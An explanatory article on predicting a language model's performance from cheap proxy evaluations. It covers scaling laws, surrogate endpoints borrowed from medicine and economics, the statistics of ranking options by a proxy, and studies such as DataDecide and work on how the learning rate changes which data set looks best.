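# Predicting a Model's Capabilities from Cheap Proxy Evaluations Instead of Full Training Runs

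## Why developers need to predict a model before training it

A large language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the model is shown trillions of tokens, and its parameters are adjusted after each batch to make its predictions slightly better. For a large model, this takes weeks or months on hundreds or thousands of specialised chips. Developers must first make many decisions, such as which text to use, how to arrange the network and how fast to adjust the parameters, and they only find out whether they chose well once the model is finished. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) points out that a team can usually afford to train a model of this size only once.

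Developers therefore use a cheaper measurement, called a proxy, to predict the expensive result. That result is the target, usually the finished model's score on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

### The stages of building a model

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) is a convenient guide to model development because it documents every stage of how a project led by the Allen Institute for AI built a family of models. A team first gathers text from the web, scientific papers and code, removes duplicates and filters out text that looks low-quality. The Olmo team drew a mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion. A typical decision at this stage is how many times to repeat a small but good collection of text before repetition stops helping.

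Developers next choose the architecture, the plan by which the network's layers process each token. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares a new design with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 while keeping most other things equal. The new design needed 35 per cent fewer tokens to reach the same average error in predicting web text, and 49 per cent fewer to reach the same accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Both measurements favour the new design, but they give different estimates of how much it helps. Developers also choose training settings, including the learning rate (how far each adjustment moves the parameters) and the split of a fixed budget between a bigger model and more text.

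The main training run, or pretraining, takes up most of the schedule. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, it lasted about 47 days, including two shorter phases at the end. Developers save checkpoints, or copies of the parameters, which they can test or return to. They also make decisions during the run. For example, the Olmo team trained two versions of one late phase side by side, on 100 billion tokens each, merged the results and used evaluations to choose a final checkpoint.

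Post-training then turns the text predictor into a model that follows instructions and uses tools. It uses example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. This took the Olmo team another nine days, because they ran each stage several times with different learning rates. Developers constantly have to decide which faults deserve new training examples. In Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026), a test of AI agents on research tasks of this kind, one agent found that the model it had to improve left out a required argument in roughly 84 per cent of its early calls to a retrieval tool, and the agent generated examples aimed at that fault.

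The last element is the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop to work in. In another Vals AI task, the model grades web applications, and the harness's developer must choose whether the model reads the source code, clicks through the running application, or does both.

Training and evaluating Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days on 1,024 chips. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, which covers running the recipe they had already chosen but not the search for it.

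### Loss, compute and the basic scaling law

The most common proxy is loss, which is measured on text the model did not train on. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text, and lower is better. Developers usually measure a training run's compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A run uses roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, so its compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

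A scaling law ties these together. It is a curve that researchers fit to a set of small training runs and then extend to a larger one. Hoffmann and colleagues proposed the form that most later work uses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the loss added because the model has a finite number of parameters, N, and B/D^b is the loss added because it was trained on a finite amount of text, D. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. All five constants are estimated by fitting the formula, and their values are specific to one architecture and one kind of data. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) found in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* that all five often differ dramatically from one model family to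 another.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 data points from a figure in the 2022 paper and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. With these constants, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, about 10²³ FLOP, should reach a loss of 1.82 + 0.18 + 0.06 = 2.06. A model with 290 million parameters trained on 5.8 billion tokens, about 10¹⁹ FLOP, should reach 1.82 + 0.55 + 0.56 = 2.93. The larger model typically assigns the correct next token a probability of about one in eight, and the smaller one about one in nineteen. Doubling the parameters reduces the middle term by about 21 per cent and leaves the other two unchanged.

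Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants give 2.00 for the larger model instead of 2.06, because their fitting software stopped too early. The difference is small, but Besiroglu and colleagues showed that the original constants imply that the best ratio for a given budget is about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues actually used. A good fit also doesn't guarantee a good forecast. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) confirms that the formula describes the original runs well, but shows that its predictions get worse as the gap in compute widens between the runs used for fitting and the runs being predicted.

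### How the practice arose

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, showed that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. This made it reasonable to plan a large run from small ones. They also advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on model size. With ten times the compute, developers were to make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice, training both GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Gopher, with 280 billion, on about 300 billion tokens.

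Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that a model's parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of benchmarks.

Part of the earlier error came from a faulty proxy. Kaplan and colleagues used losses from the middle of runs whose learning rate was scheduled for longer training. A model partway through its schedule does worse than one whose schedule ends at that point, so short training looked less effective than it was. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives a similar explanation. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers have attributed the disagreement to how each team counted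 parameters, warmed up the learning rate and tuned its small models. Whatever the causes, a bias in cheap experiments shaped several of the most expensive models of their time.

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, so developers often train a smaller model for much longer. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, for example, was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter.

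### Ranking options and forecasting a level

People use "prediction" here to mean either forecasting which option will turn out better or forecasting what score the finished model will get.

A team choosing between two data sets needs to predict which one will produce the higher score, even if the predicted scores are off. Suppose the team uses small runs to predict that a full-size model will score 60 on a benchmark if trained on data set A and 55 if trained on B. If the models then score 70 and 66, the predictions were off by 10 and 11 points, but the team still picked the right data. If the team had instead predicted 68 for A and 67 for B, and the models had scored 67 and 68, it would have picked the wrong data even though each prediction was off by only one point.

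*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) measures prediction error and decision accuracy separately. Prediction error is the difference between the forecast and actual scores. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of options that the proxy puts in the same order as the target does, so guessing scores about 50 per cent. Twenty-five data sets make 300 pairs, so with a decision accuracy of 80 per cent, the proxy would put 60 pairs in the wrong order.

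A developer choosing between data sets of equal cost only needs to predict how the resulting models will rank. To decide whether a run is worth paying for, or what precautions the finished model will need, the developer has to predict how capable the model will be. Many decisions fall between these two cases. For example, if the better architecture is also slower, the team needs to know how much better it is.

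Ranking options is often easier than predicting how well each will perform, because an error that affects them all equally doesn't change their order. Choshen and colleagues found that scaling laws seldom predict loss to within 4 per cent, and that repeating a run from a different random start can by itself change the loss by about as much. They still consider errors of up to 20 per cent tolerable for telling many design choices apart, because many of the changes people test make a larger difference than that.

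But rankings can also change with size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) uses fits on small models to choose how often to repeat a limited corpus when training a larger model, without predicting the larger model's absolute loss. For models of 80 million parameters, all four choices matched the best count measured. At 520 million, two more flexible versions of the fit chose four repetitions for each of three corpora. On two of these corpora, the resulting loss was more than 1.1 above the best available, a larger gap than the one between the two models in the worked example above. These checks were also retrospective, because the formula was developed after the experiments.

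### Two ways of saving

A developer can cut costs by training less or by testing less. Training less usually means building a proxy model (a small model used only to learn about a larger one) or stopping a run early and extrapolating from its checkpoints. Testing less applies when the model already exists but is expensive to evaluate, which may require human experts to grade answers or programs to run for hours.

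Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) run two separate experiments in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. In one, they rank 18 existing models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, by passing expert solutions through each model and recording the probabilities it gives to the expert's words. This requires no generated answers or new training. In the other, they compare 25 collections of training text using proxy models with 4 to 90 million parameters.

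A small model may respond to a change in a way that a large one would not, while a proxy test may measure the wrong ability even when it is run on the right model. Developers often have to accept both risks, because the target model's own test is too hard for a small model. Ettinger and colleagues had this problem. On some tasks their small models did no better than chance, and on others noise hid the differences between them. They pooled related tasks, substituted other metrics, and added questions where scores were unsteady.

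### What a comparison of 25 data sets costs

A team might have 25 candidate data sets and plan a training run of 10²³ FLOP. This is a realistic size, since the 7-billion-parameter model that Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to forecast in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* took 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The team can train a full model on each data set, or train a small model on each with 0.01 per cent of the compute, which is 10¹⁹ FLOP per model.

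The dollar cost of a training run is its total FLOP divided by the FLOP a chip completes in an hour, multiplied by the chip's hourly rent. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At a quarter of that peak and a rent of $2 an hour, both within the ranges they assume, an hour of use costs $2 and completes about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

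| | 25 full runs | 25 small runs |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per run | 10²³ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Total compute | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Chip-hours per run | about 112,000 | about 11 |
| Total cost | about $5.6 million | about $560 |

Comparing the 25 datasets with small runs takes 10,000 times less compute than comparing them with full runs. The overall saving is smaller because the team must still train a full model on the winning dataset, whereas 25 full runs would already have produced that model. The total is 1.0025 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twenty-fifth of the compute for 25 full runs. Choosing the data this way adds a quarter of one per cent to the compute for the final run.

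This is the favourable case. Lourie and colleagues needed 256 combinations of training settings at each size before their small models yielded an accurate scaling law. If every data set required a search that wide, the small runs would use 6.4 × 10²² FLOP, nearly two-thirds of a full run. (They studied changes to the model with the data held fixed, and expect comparisons of data to need other techniques.)

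The 0.01 per cent comes from Magnusson and colleagues, who got more than 80 per cent of pairs right at that fraction on several benchmarks. But their target was a 1-billion-parameter model trained with about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute for the run in this example. Their experiments can't show whether the same fraction is enough for a target of 10²³ FLOP.

### Why it matters for forecasts of AI progress

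Experiments already take up a large share of AI companies' budgets. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and for 12.3 and 22.6 per cent at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. The rest paid for experiments like those described here, but also for synthetic data and unreleased models. Even so, the sums are large. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025.

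Companies with less money reach this limit first. Epoch AI's comparison of rich and poor developers lists difficulty running experiments among the handicaps of having little compute. The same limit applies to AI systems that do research. Vals AI notes that the number of experiments they can run depends on how much compute they have and how efficiently they use it. METR (2026), which assesses risks from advanced AI, studies how far AI could speed up its own development to learn whether to expect capabilities to grow faster.

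That forecast depends on how much compute it takes to test an idea reliably. If a test needs only 0.01 per cent of the compute for a full run, researchers can run 10,000 experiments with the compute for one full run, and a shortage of chips holds research back much less than the size of the final runs would suggest. If a test needs a tenth of a full run, they can run only ten. Researchers disagree about which figure is closer to the truth.

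## What makes one measurement a good stand-in for another

Medical researchers faced this problem decades before language model developers did. A trial may take years to show whether a cancer drug helps patients live longer, so researchers look for an earlier sign, such as a shrinking tumour. They call this sign a surrogate endpoint, and much of the theory of proxies began with attempts to work out when a surrogate can replace the real outcome.

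### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict criterion. Once researchers know how a patient has done on the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received must give them no further information about the true outcome. With W for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome, the condition is

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

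For a developer, W could be the choice of data set, S the loss of a small model trained on it, and Y the finished model's score. The criterion would hold if any two data sets that gave the small model the same loss also gave the finished model the same score on average. It could easily fail if one data set had a lot of code, which might leave the small model's average loss unchanged but make the finished model better at programming.

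A treatment can improve a surrogate that correlates with the outcome and still make the outcome worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Patients with ventricular arrhythmias, a kind of irregular heartbeat, are more likely to die of heart disease, so a drug that reduced arrhythmias looked likely to save lives, and it won approval. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts that later trials linked the drug to a significantly higher risk of cardiac death.

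*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) explains that patients who do well on a surrogate may also do well in the end, even when treatments that improve the surrogate do not improve the final outcome. It discusses an analysis of 12 breast cancer trials with 11,955 patients, where the surrogate was the complete disappearance of the tumour after drug treatment before surgery. Patients whose tumour disappeared went on to relapse, die or suffer a similar event at 0.44 times the rate of the others. Yet a treatment's effect on tumour disappearance explained only 3 per cent of the variation in its effect on those later events.

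One possible reason is that some patients have milder disease to begin with. They respond better to the drug and also live longer, so response and survival are correlated whether or not the drug extends life.

### Why agreement across existing models can mislead

Size can have the same effect among language models. Larger models score higher on nearly every test, so scores on almost any two tests will correlate when a researcher compares models of very different sizes.

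Suppose model size accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in each of two test scores, and the remaining variation in one is unrelated to the remaining variation in the other. The two scores then have a correlation of 0.9 across all the models but zero among models of the same size. A developer choosing between two data sets for a model of fixed size could not use one test to predict which data set would give the higher score on the other.

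Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, removed the effect of size by comparing 50 models with 1 billion parameters each. The models differed in their training data and in the task they learned from. The study tried to predict each model's score after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, normally improves along with scores as models grow. Among these same-size models, ranking by perplexity put only 33 to 38 per cent of pairs in the right order, depending on the task, which is worse than guessing.

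The choice of models probably explains part of this. Some were trained to fill in gaps in a passage, while ordinary perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token. When Zeng and colleagues measured perplexity on gap-filling instead, it ordered 61 to 70 per cent of pairs correctly. The best single proxy for each task reached 70 to 77 per cent. Ordinary perplexity might not fail so badly for a team that varies only its data, but the experiment shows that a correlation across model sizes can reverse among models of the same size.

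### Combining several short-term measures

Economists have a similar problem with social programmes, whose effects on people's careers take years to appear. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction of the long-term outcome. They start with a group of people for whom they know both the early measurements and the long-term outcome, and fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the measurements. In a second group, an experiment has shown how the programme changes the early measurements. In the simplest version, they multiply each change by that measurement's regression coefficient and add up the results.

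Athey and colleagues tested this on a job training programme in California that had followed participants for nine years. In Riverside County, the programme had raised average employment over the whole period by 6.4 percentage points. They hid Riverside's long-term results, fitted the index on three other places, and estimated the effect from the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare records. Their estimate was 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect over those six quarters would last gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the programme's benefits faded. With only one quarter of data, the index gave 1.1 points, so one quarter was too little for it to work.

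The method depends on the early measurements together satisfying Prentice's criterion, which is more plausible with several measurements than with one. For example, a misleading advertisement may attract clicks from people who aren't interested in the product, and measuring how long they then spend on the website helps reveal this. Athey and colleagues make the same argument for using several school tests, since teachers can prepare pupils for a single test without improving their long-run prospects.

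The method also assumes that the early measurements predict the outcome in the same way in both groups. New model designs can break this assumption. Olmo Hybrid's design improved MMLU scores more than its lower loss would suggest, so an index fitted to the older design's loss and MMLU scores would have underestimated Olmo Hybrid's MMLU score.

More measurements don't necessarily remove the bias from hidden common causes either. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that an unmeasured factor that affects both the early and late outcomes can make the index overestimate a treatment's effect, even when the whole effect passes through the early outcomes. An index fitted to released models of different sizes would have this problem unless it took size into account.

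### Learning from past experiments

Technology companies run enough experiments to check their proxies directly. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define a proxy's quality as the correlation, across experiments, between the measured effect on the proxy and the true effect on the target:

quality = r / √(1 + noise/signal)

Here r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and the true effects on the target. Noise is the variance of the measurement error in an experiment, and small test sets are one source of it. Signal is the variance of the true effects on the proxy across experiments.

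The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose proxy A has r = 0.9 but as much noise as signal, while proxy B has r = 0.7 and only a tenth as much noise as signal. Their qualities are 0.64 and 0.67, so B is slightly better. If the experiment is ten times larger, the noise falls to a tenth and the qualities become 0.86 and 0.70, so A is clearly better. According to *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026), a company with an excellent proxy should run more and smaller experiments than one with a poor proxy, provided that large experiments are costly.

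Tripuraneni and colleagues tested their approach on 307 experiments with a recommendation system. On held-out experiments, a weighted combination of three metrics had a quality of 0.30, which is low but higher than the best single metric's 0.26.

A proxy can also agree with the target most of the time and still miss many good changes. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data at Netflix with the effects measured on day 63. The statistical conclusions matched about 95 per cent of the time, but the proxy found as few as 65 per cent of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the 63-day results.

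### From correlation to correct decisions

A simple model turns a correlation into decision accuracy, the share of pairs that a proxy puts in the right order. Let X be an option's proxy score and Y its target score, both in standard deviations from the average option. Assume that X and Y follow a joint normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve) with correlation ρ. Then

Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) Z

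where Z is a standard normal variable unrelated to X. Tripuraneni and colleagues give the probability that proxy and target are both above average as 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π, and the probability that both are below average is the same. The difference between two independent options follows the same kind of distribution with the same ρ, so adding the two probabilities gives

decision accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

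A correlation of 0.5 gives 67 per cent, 0.81 gives 80 per cent, and 0.95 gives 90 per cent. Tripuraneni and colleagues' combined metric, at 0.30, would match the direction of an effect about 60 per cent of the time. Many studies report Spearman's rank correlation, which compares orderings instead of scores. In this model, Spearman's correlation is close to ρ (0.80 when ρ is 0.81), so the formula also works roughly for those studies.

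Most ranking mistakes involve options with similar target scores. With ρ = 0.81, the proxy correctly orders 97 per cent of pairs whose target scores differ by two standard deviations, but only 60 per cent of pairs that differ by a quarter of a standard deviation. Zeng and colleagues also found much lower accuracy among models whose final scores were close.

### Picking the best of many options

Developers often test many options and keep the one with the highest proxy score. If they test k options, the winner's average proxy score is the expected maximum of k standard normal variables, which is 1.54 for 10 options and 2.51 for 100. Its expected target score is ρ times that amount.

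With 10 options and ρ = 0.8, the expected gain over an average option is 0.8 × 1.54 = 1.23 standard deviations. With 100 options and ρ = 0.5, it is 0.5 × 2.51 = 1.25. The weaker proxy does just as well, so it is the better choice if each test costs less than a tenth as much. However, the chance of picking a worse-than-average option is about 8 per cent with the weaker proxy and 5 per cent with the stronger one.

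| Options tested | Gain at ρ = 0.5 | Gain at ρ = 0.6 | Gain at ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 1.94 | 2.59 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 2.31 | 3.08 |

The gain from testing more options shrinks quickly. At ρ = 0.5, going from 10 to 100 options adds 0.48, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 0.31. A team already testing 1,000 options would gain slightly more by raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 than by testing ten times as many.

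*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) reached a similar conclusion about drug discovery, where companies screen huge numbers of molecules for the few that will succeed in patients. In its model, a change of 0.1 in the correlation between test results and outcomes in patients can offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of molecules screened. The paper suggests that companies came to rely on fast tests that predicted less about patients. This may help explain why the cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though screening became far cheaper. The explanation is a hypothesis, since nobody measured most of the correlations.

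The winner will also usually do worse on the target than its proxy score suggests, an effect called regression to the mean. An option can come first partly because it is good and partly because its proxy score happens to overstate how good it is, and only the first part carries over to the target. In the example with 100 options and ρ = 0.5, the winner is 2.51 standard deviations above average on the proxy but only 1.25 above average on the target. A developer can correct for this by multiplying the winner's lead over the average by ρ, but needs past comparisons of the proxy with the target to estimate ρ.

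### Where the model breaks down

These formulas assume that the options are independent and equally promising on average. A hundred minor variations on one idea don't count as 100 independent options, and if a team has already tried its best ideas, the next 90 may be worse.

A correlation measured on a wide range of options also overstates how well a proxy can distinguish between the good ones. Under the normal model, if ρ is 0.8 across all options, it is only about 0.48 within the tenth that score highest on the proxy, because those options differ less from one another. This matters to developers who have already discarded the obviously bad options.

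The worst problems come from the tails, where real distributions may be very different from a bell curve. Suppose one data set in a hundred contains the proxy's test questions, so that it always scores highest on the proxy when it is present but is only average on the target. A team has a 10 per cent chance of including such a data set if it tests 10, and a 63 per cent chance if it tests 100. The expected gain falls from 1.23 to 1.11 for 10 data sets at ρ = 0.8, and from 1.25 to 0.46 for 100 at ρ = 0.5. Testing 100 data sets with the weaker proxy therefore no longer matches testing 10 with the stronger one, although the flaw would barely change either correlation in a small validation study. Automated agents that search through thousands of options are especially exposed to this kind of over-optimisation.

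### When decisions follow one another

A developer has to choose the data, architecture, training settings, post-training and harness, often using a different proxy for each. If each proxy picks the best option 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the developer will make all five choices correctly about 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵).

The wrong choices mostly lose little, because they are mostly between nearly equal options. In the normal model, a proxy with ρ = 0.81 captures 81 per cent of the gain that a perfect one would. If the gains from the five stages simply add up, the team also captures 81 per cent of the total.

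The errors may not be independent. If all five proxies use the same small model, one flaw in it could affect every decision. If the errors always occurred together, the team would get all five decisions right 80 per cent of the time and all five wrong the other 20 per cent. With independent errors, it would get all five wrong only about once in 3,000 attempts.

The gains from separate changes also don't always add up. The best data set under one learning rate may not be the best under another, so a later decision can make an earlier choice wrong. Five two-way choices make 32 possible recipes, and testing each change separately against one baseline covers only six of them, counting the baseline.

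Interactions between stages can also help, because later stages can repair earlier mistakes. Buyse and colleagues note that doctors may give more aggressive treatment to breast cancer patients whose tumours haven't disappeared. If that treatment works, patients who started on a weaker drug may live as long as those who started on a stronger one. Similarly, developers can aim post-training at the faults they find in a model. This makes a bad early choice less harmful, but it also means the early proxy predicts the final result less accurately.

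A proxy that once worked well can stop working when the later stages change, and colorectal cancer may be an example. In ten trials from a time when patients had few options after their first treatment failed, a treatment's effect on the time before the disease worsened explained 98 per cent of the variation in its effect on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, when more follow-up treatments were available, it explained 46 per cent. Under the normal model, decision accuracy would fall from about 95 to 74 per cent, though these estimates are uncertain.

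Developers can also narrow down a pool of options in several stages. Scannell and Bosley show that each stage multiplies the ratio of good to bad options by the share of good options it keeps, divided by the share of bad ones it keeps. If one option in 100 is good, and each of three stages keeps 80 per cent of the good options and 20 per cent of the bad ones, the ratio rises from 1:99 to 64:99. About 39 per cent of the remaining options are then good, but the three stages have discarded nearly half of the good options.

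The calculation only works if "good" refers to the final result. Scannell and Bosley warn that drug companies usually check each stage against the next one instead. A developer does the same by checking small-model loss against the pretrained model's score, and that score against the final score after post-training. If both correlations are 0.8 (counting lower loss as better), the correlation between small-model loss and the final score could be anywhere from 0.28 to 1. If both are 0.7, it could be slightly negative.

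## Small training runs that choose between data sets

Checking whether a small run chose the right data requires training the large model on the rejected data as well. Developers rarely do this, because the proxy is meant to avoid those runs. Magnusson and colleagues did it for every data set in DataDecide, so their experiment is the most direct test of how well small runs choose.

### Twenty-five data sets at fourteen sizes

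The 25 data sets reflect choices that data teams commonly face. Some are public collections of web text, such as C4 and FineWeb-Edu. Some are versions of one collection with a part removed, such as Dolma without its code or its Reddit posts. Others come from filtering the same web pages for quality more or less strictly, or from mixing two collections in different proportions.

On each data set, Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, always with 100 training tokens per parameter. They trained each model three times with different random seeds, which change the initial parameters and the order of the text, for a total of 1,050 models. The work took about 820,000 hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $1.6 million at $2 an hour.

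The target was the 1-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, averaged again over the three seeds. The compute for a few of the sizes, from C ≈ 6ND, shows how cheap the proxies are:

| Model size | Training tokens | FLOP | Share of target's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 0.4 billion | 8.9 × 10¹⁵ | 0.001% |
| 10 million | 1 billion | 5.9 × 10¹⁶ | 0.008% |
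| 150 million | 15 billion | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2% |
| 530 million | 53 billion | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 24% |
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 7.1 × 10²⁰ | 100% |

Ranking the data sets by the scores of the 150-million-parameter models put about 80 per cent of pairs in the right order and took about 2 per cent of the target model's compute for each data set. The figure of 0.01 per cent is for a model with about 10 million parameters. It applies only to some benchmarks, and only when researchers score the small model by the probability it gives to the correct answer.

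Decision accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time compute grew tenfold. For the same compute, stopping a larger model's training early worked as well as training a smaller one to the end.

No proxy could have ranked every pair reliably, because the target scores are noisy. Models with 1 billion parameters trained on the same data with different seeds often got different scores, with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points on most tasks for some data sets. Averaging three runs reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

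### Fitting curves instead of ranking at one size

A ranking at a single size can't show that one data set will overtake another as models grow. A team could instead train several sizes on each data set, fit a scaling law, and choose the data set with the highest predicted score. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of doing this. Their standard version first predicts loss from compute, then accuracy from loss:

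L(C) = A/C^α + E

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The second formula is an S-shaped curve, in which accuracy starts near the guessing rate, rises and then levels off. When fitted to every size below the target, the standard version missed the target's accuracy by 3.1 points on average, and the best version by 2.6. One version with separate terms for parameters and tokens missed by 65 points, probably because the two always grew together in these experiments, so the fit couldn't separate their effects.

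None of the eight methods chose better data than a single-size ranking with the same compute. Training models at extra sizes uses compute, and each fitted curve adds its own error to the comparison. The measured curves often crossed, although Magnusson and colleagues found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. The high accuracy of the single-size ranking suggests that few of the crossings between 150 million and 1 billion parameters mattered. Curves have more room to cross over a larger jump in size, and a better way of fitting them might then be worth the extra compute.

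### Some benchmarks are much easier to predict

Results varied widely among the ten benchmarks in the average. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, small models predicted the ranking with 100,000 times less compute than the target. HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, required far more compute. On SocialIQA, which covers social situations, predictions were poor at every size. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only checkpoints from the 1-billion-parameter runs predicted better than guessing.

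The predictable benchmarks tended to have small differences between seeds or large differences between data sets. Programming benchmarks were too hard for the small models to show useful differences in accuracy, but scoring by probability raised decision accuracy on two of them to about 80 per cent. The same change didn't help on two mathematics benchmarks. A team choosing a data set to improve mathematics would therefore have learned almost nothing from these small runs, even though overall decision accuracy was 80 per cent.

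### How the learning rate can change the winner

Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for all data sets at a given size. This looks fair, but Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that it tests the wrong thing. At a large company, one team often chooses the data and another then tunes the training settings to suit it. The data team should therefore look for the data set that gives the lowest loss after tuning:

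best data set = argmin over i of [ min over λ of loss(Dᵢ, λ) ]

Here Dᵢ is a candidate data set and λ is a choice of settings, such as the learning rate and batch size.

Wang and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM, a widely used collection of web text, and on a version filtered more strictly for repetitive documents. They trained on each at two similar learning rates, either of which a practitioner might reasonably choose. At the lower rate, DCLM gave a better loss and a better average score on five benchmarks. At the slightly higher rate, the stricter version did better on both. Wang and colleagues suggest that DCLM is better suited to a lower learning rate because its filtering is looser.

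The same thing happened with a 1-billion-parameter model trained on six blends of web text that an automatic filter had rated as better or worse. At a learning rate of 0.003, the blend with 70 per cent better-rated text came first. After the learning rate was tuned, the half-and-half blend was the best of the six, and the 70 per cent blend's loss was more than 0.05 worse. A team using the higher rate would have discarded the best data and might have concluded that the filter worked.

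### Why a small step gives a different ranking

Wang and colleagues explain the reversals with a calculation for a single training step. Let η be the learning rate. Let a measure how well the step suggested by the training data lines up with the step that would most reduce validation loss (the loss on held-out text). Let b measure how sharply the validation loss curves along the training step. The change in validation loss is then approximately

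Δ ≈ −ηa + ½η²b

The first term is the improvement from moving in a useful direction, and the second is the penalty for overshooting. Suppose data set A has a = 1.0 and b = 20, while data set B has a = 0.9 and b = 10. At a learning rate of 0.01, A looks better because it lowers the loss by 0.0090, compared with 0.0085 for B. The ranking reverses above 0.02, and at 0.05 A lowers the loss by 0.025 and B by 0.0325.

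Their remedy is to train the small models with a very low learning rate, so that the overshooting term hardly matters. They recommend about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, compared with the usual 3 × 10⁻⁴ for this kind of model. Much lower rates fail because the computer rounds the tiny adjustments to zero.

However, the single-step calculation doesn't show that the ranking at a low learning rate is the right one. In the example, the best learning rate for each data set is a/b, which lowers the loss by a²/(2b), or 0.025 for A and 0.0405 for B. B is therefore better after tuning, even though a very low learning rate would favour A.

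Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about random feature models, simple networks with a random, frozen first layer and a trainable second layer. If such a network is wide enough and its learning rate is low enough, two data sets will very probably rank in the same order as they would for an infinitely wide network. As the network widens, its best result after tuning approaches the same limit, so the ranking at a low learning rate agrees with the ranking after tuning.

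The case for the remedy rests mainly on the experiments, because the proof needs conditions that real language models don't meet. The proof assumes that each input has one correct output, but the next word in a text is partly unpredictable. It also assumes that training continues until the network has nearly converged, but a language model trained at such a low learning rate is still far from its best loss when the small run ends.

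### Correlations before and after the change

Wang and colleagues compared 23 data sets using three kinds of small model with 70 to 125 million parameters. The target models had 774 million and 1 billion parameters. For each data set, they tuned the target model over 72 combinations of six learning rates, four batch sizes and three strengths of weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters small). The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

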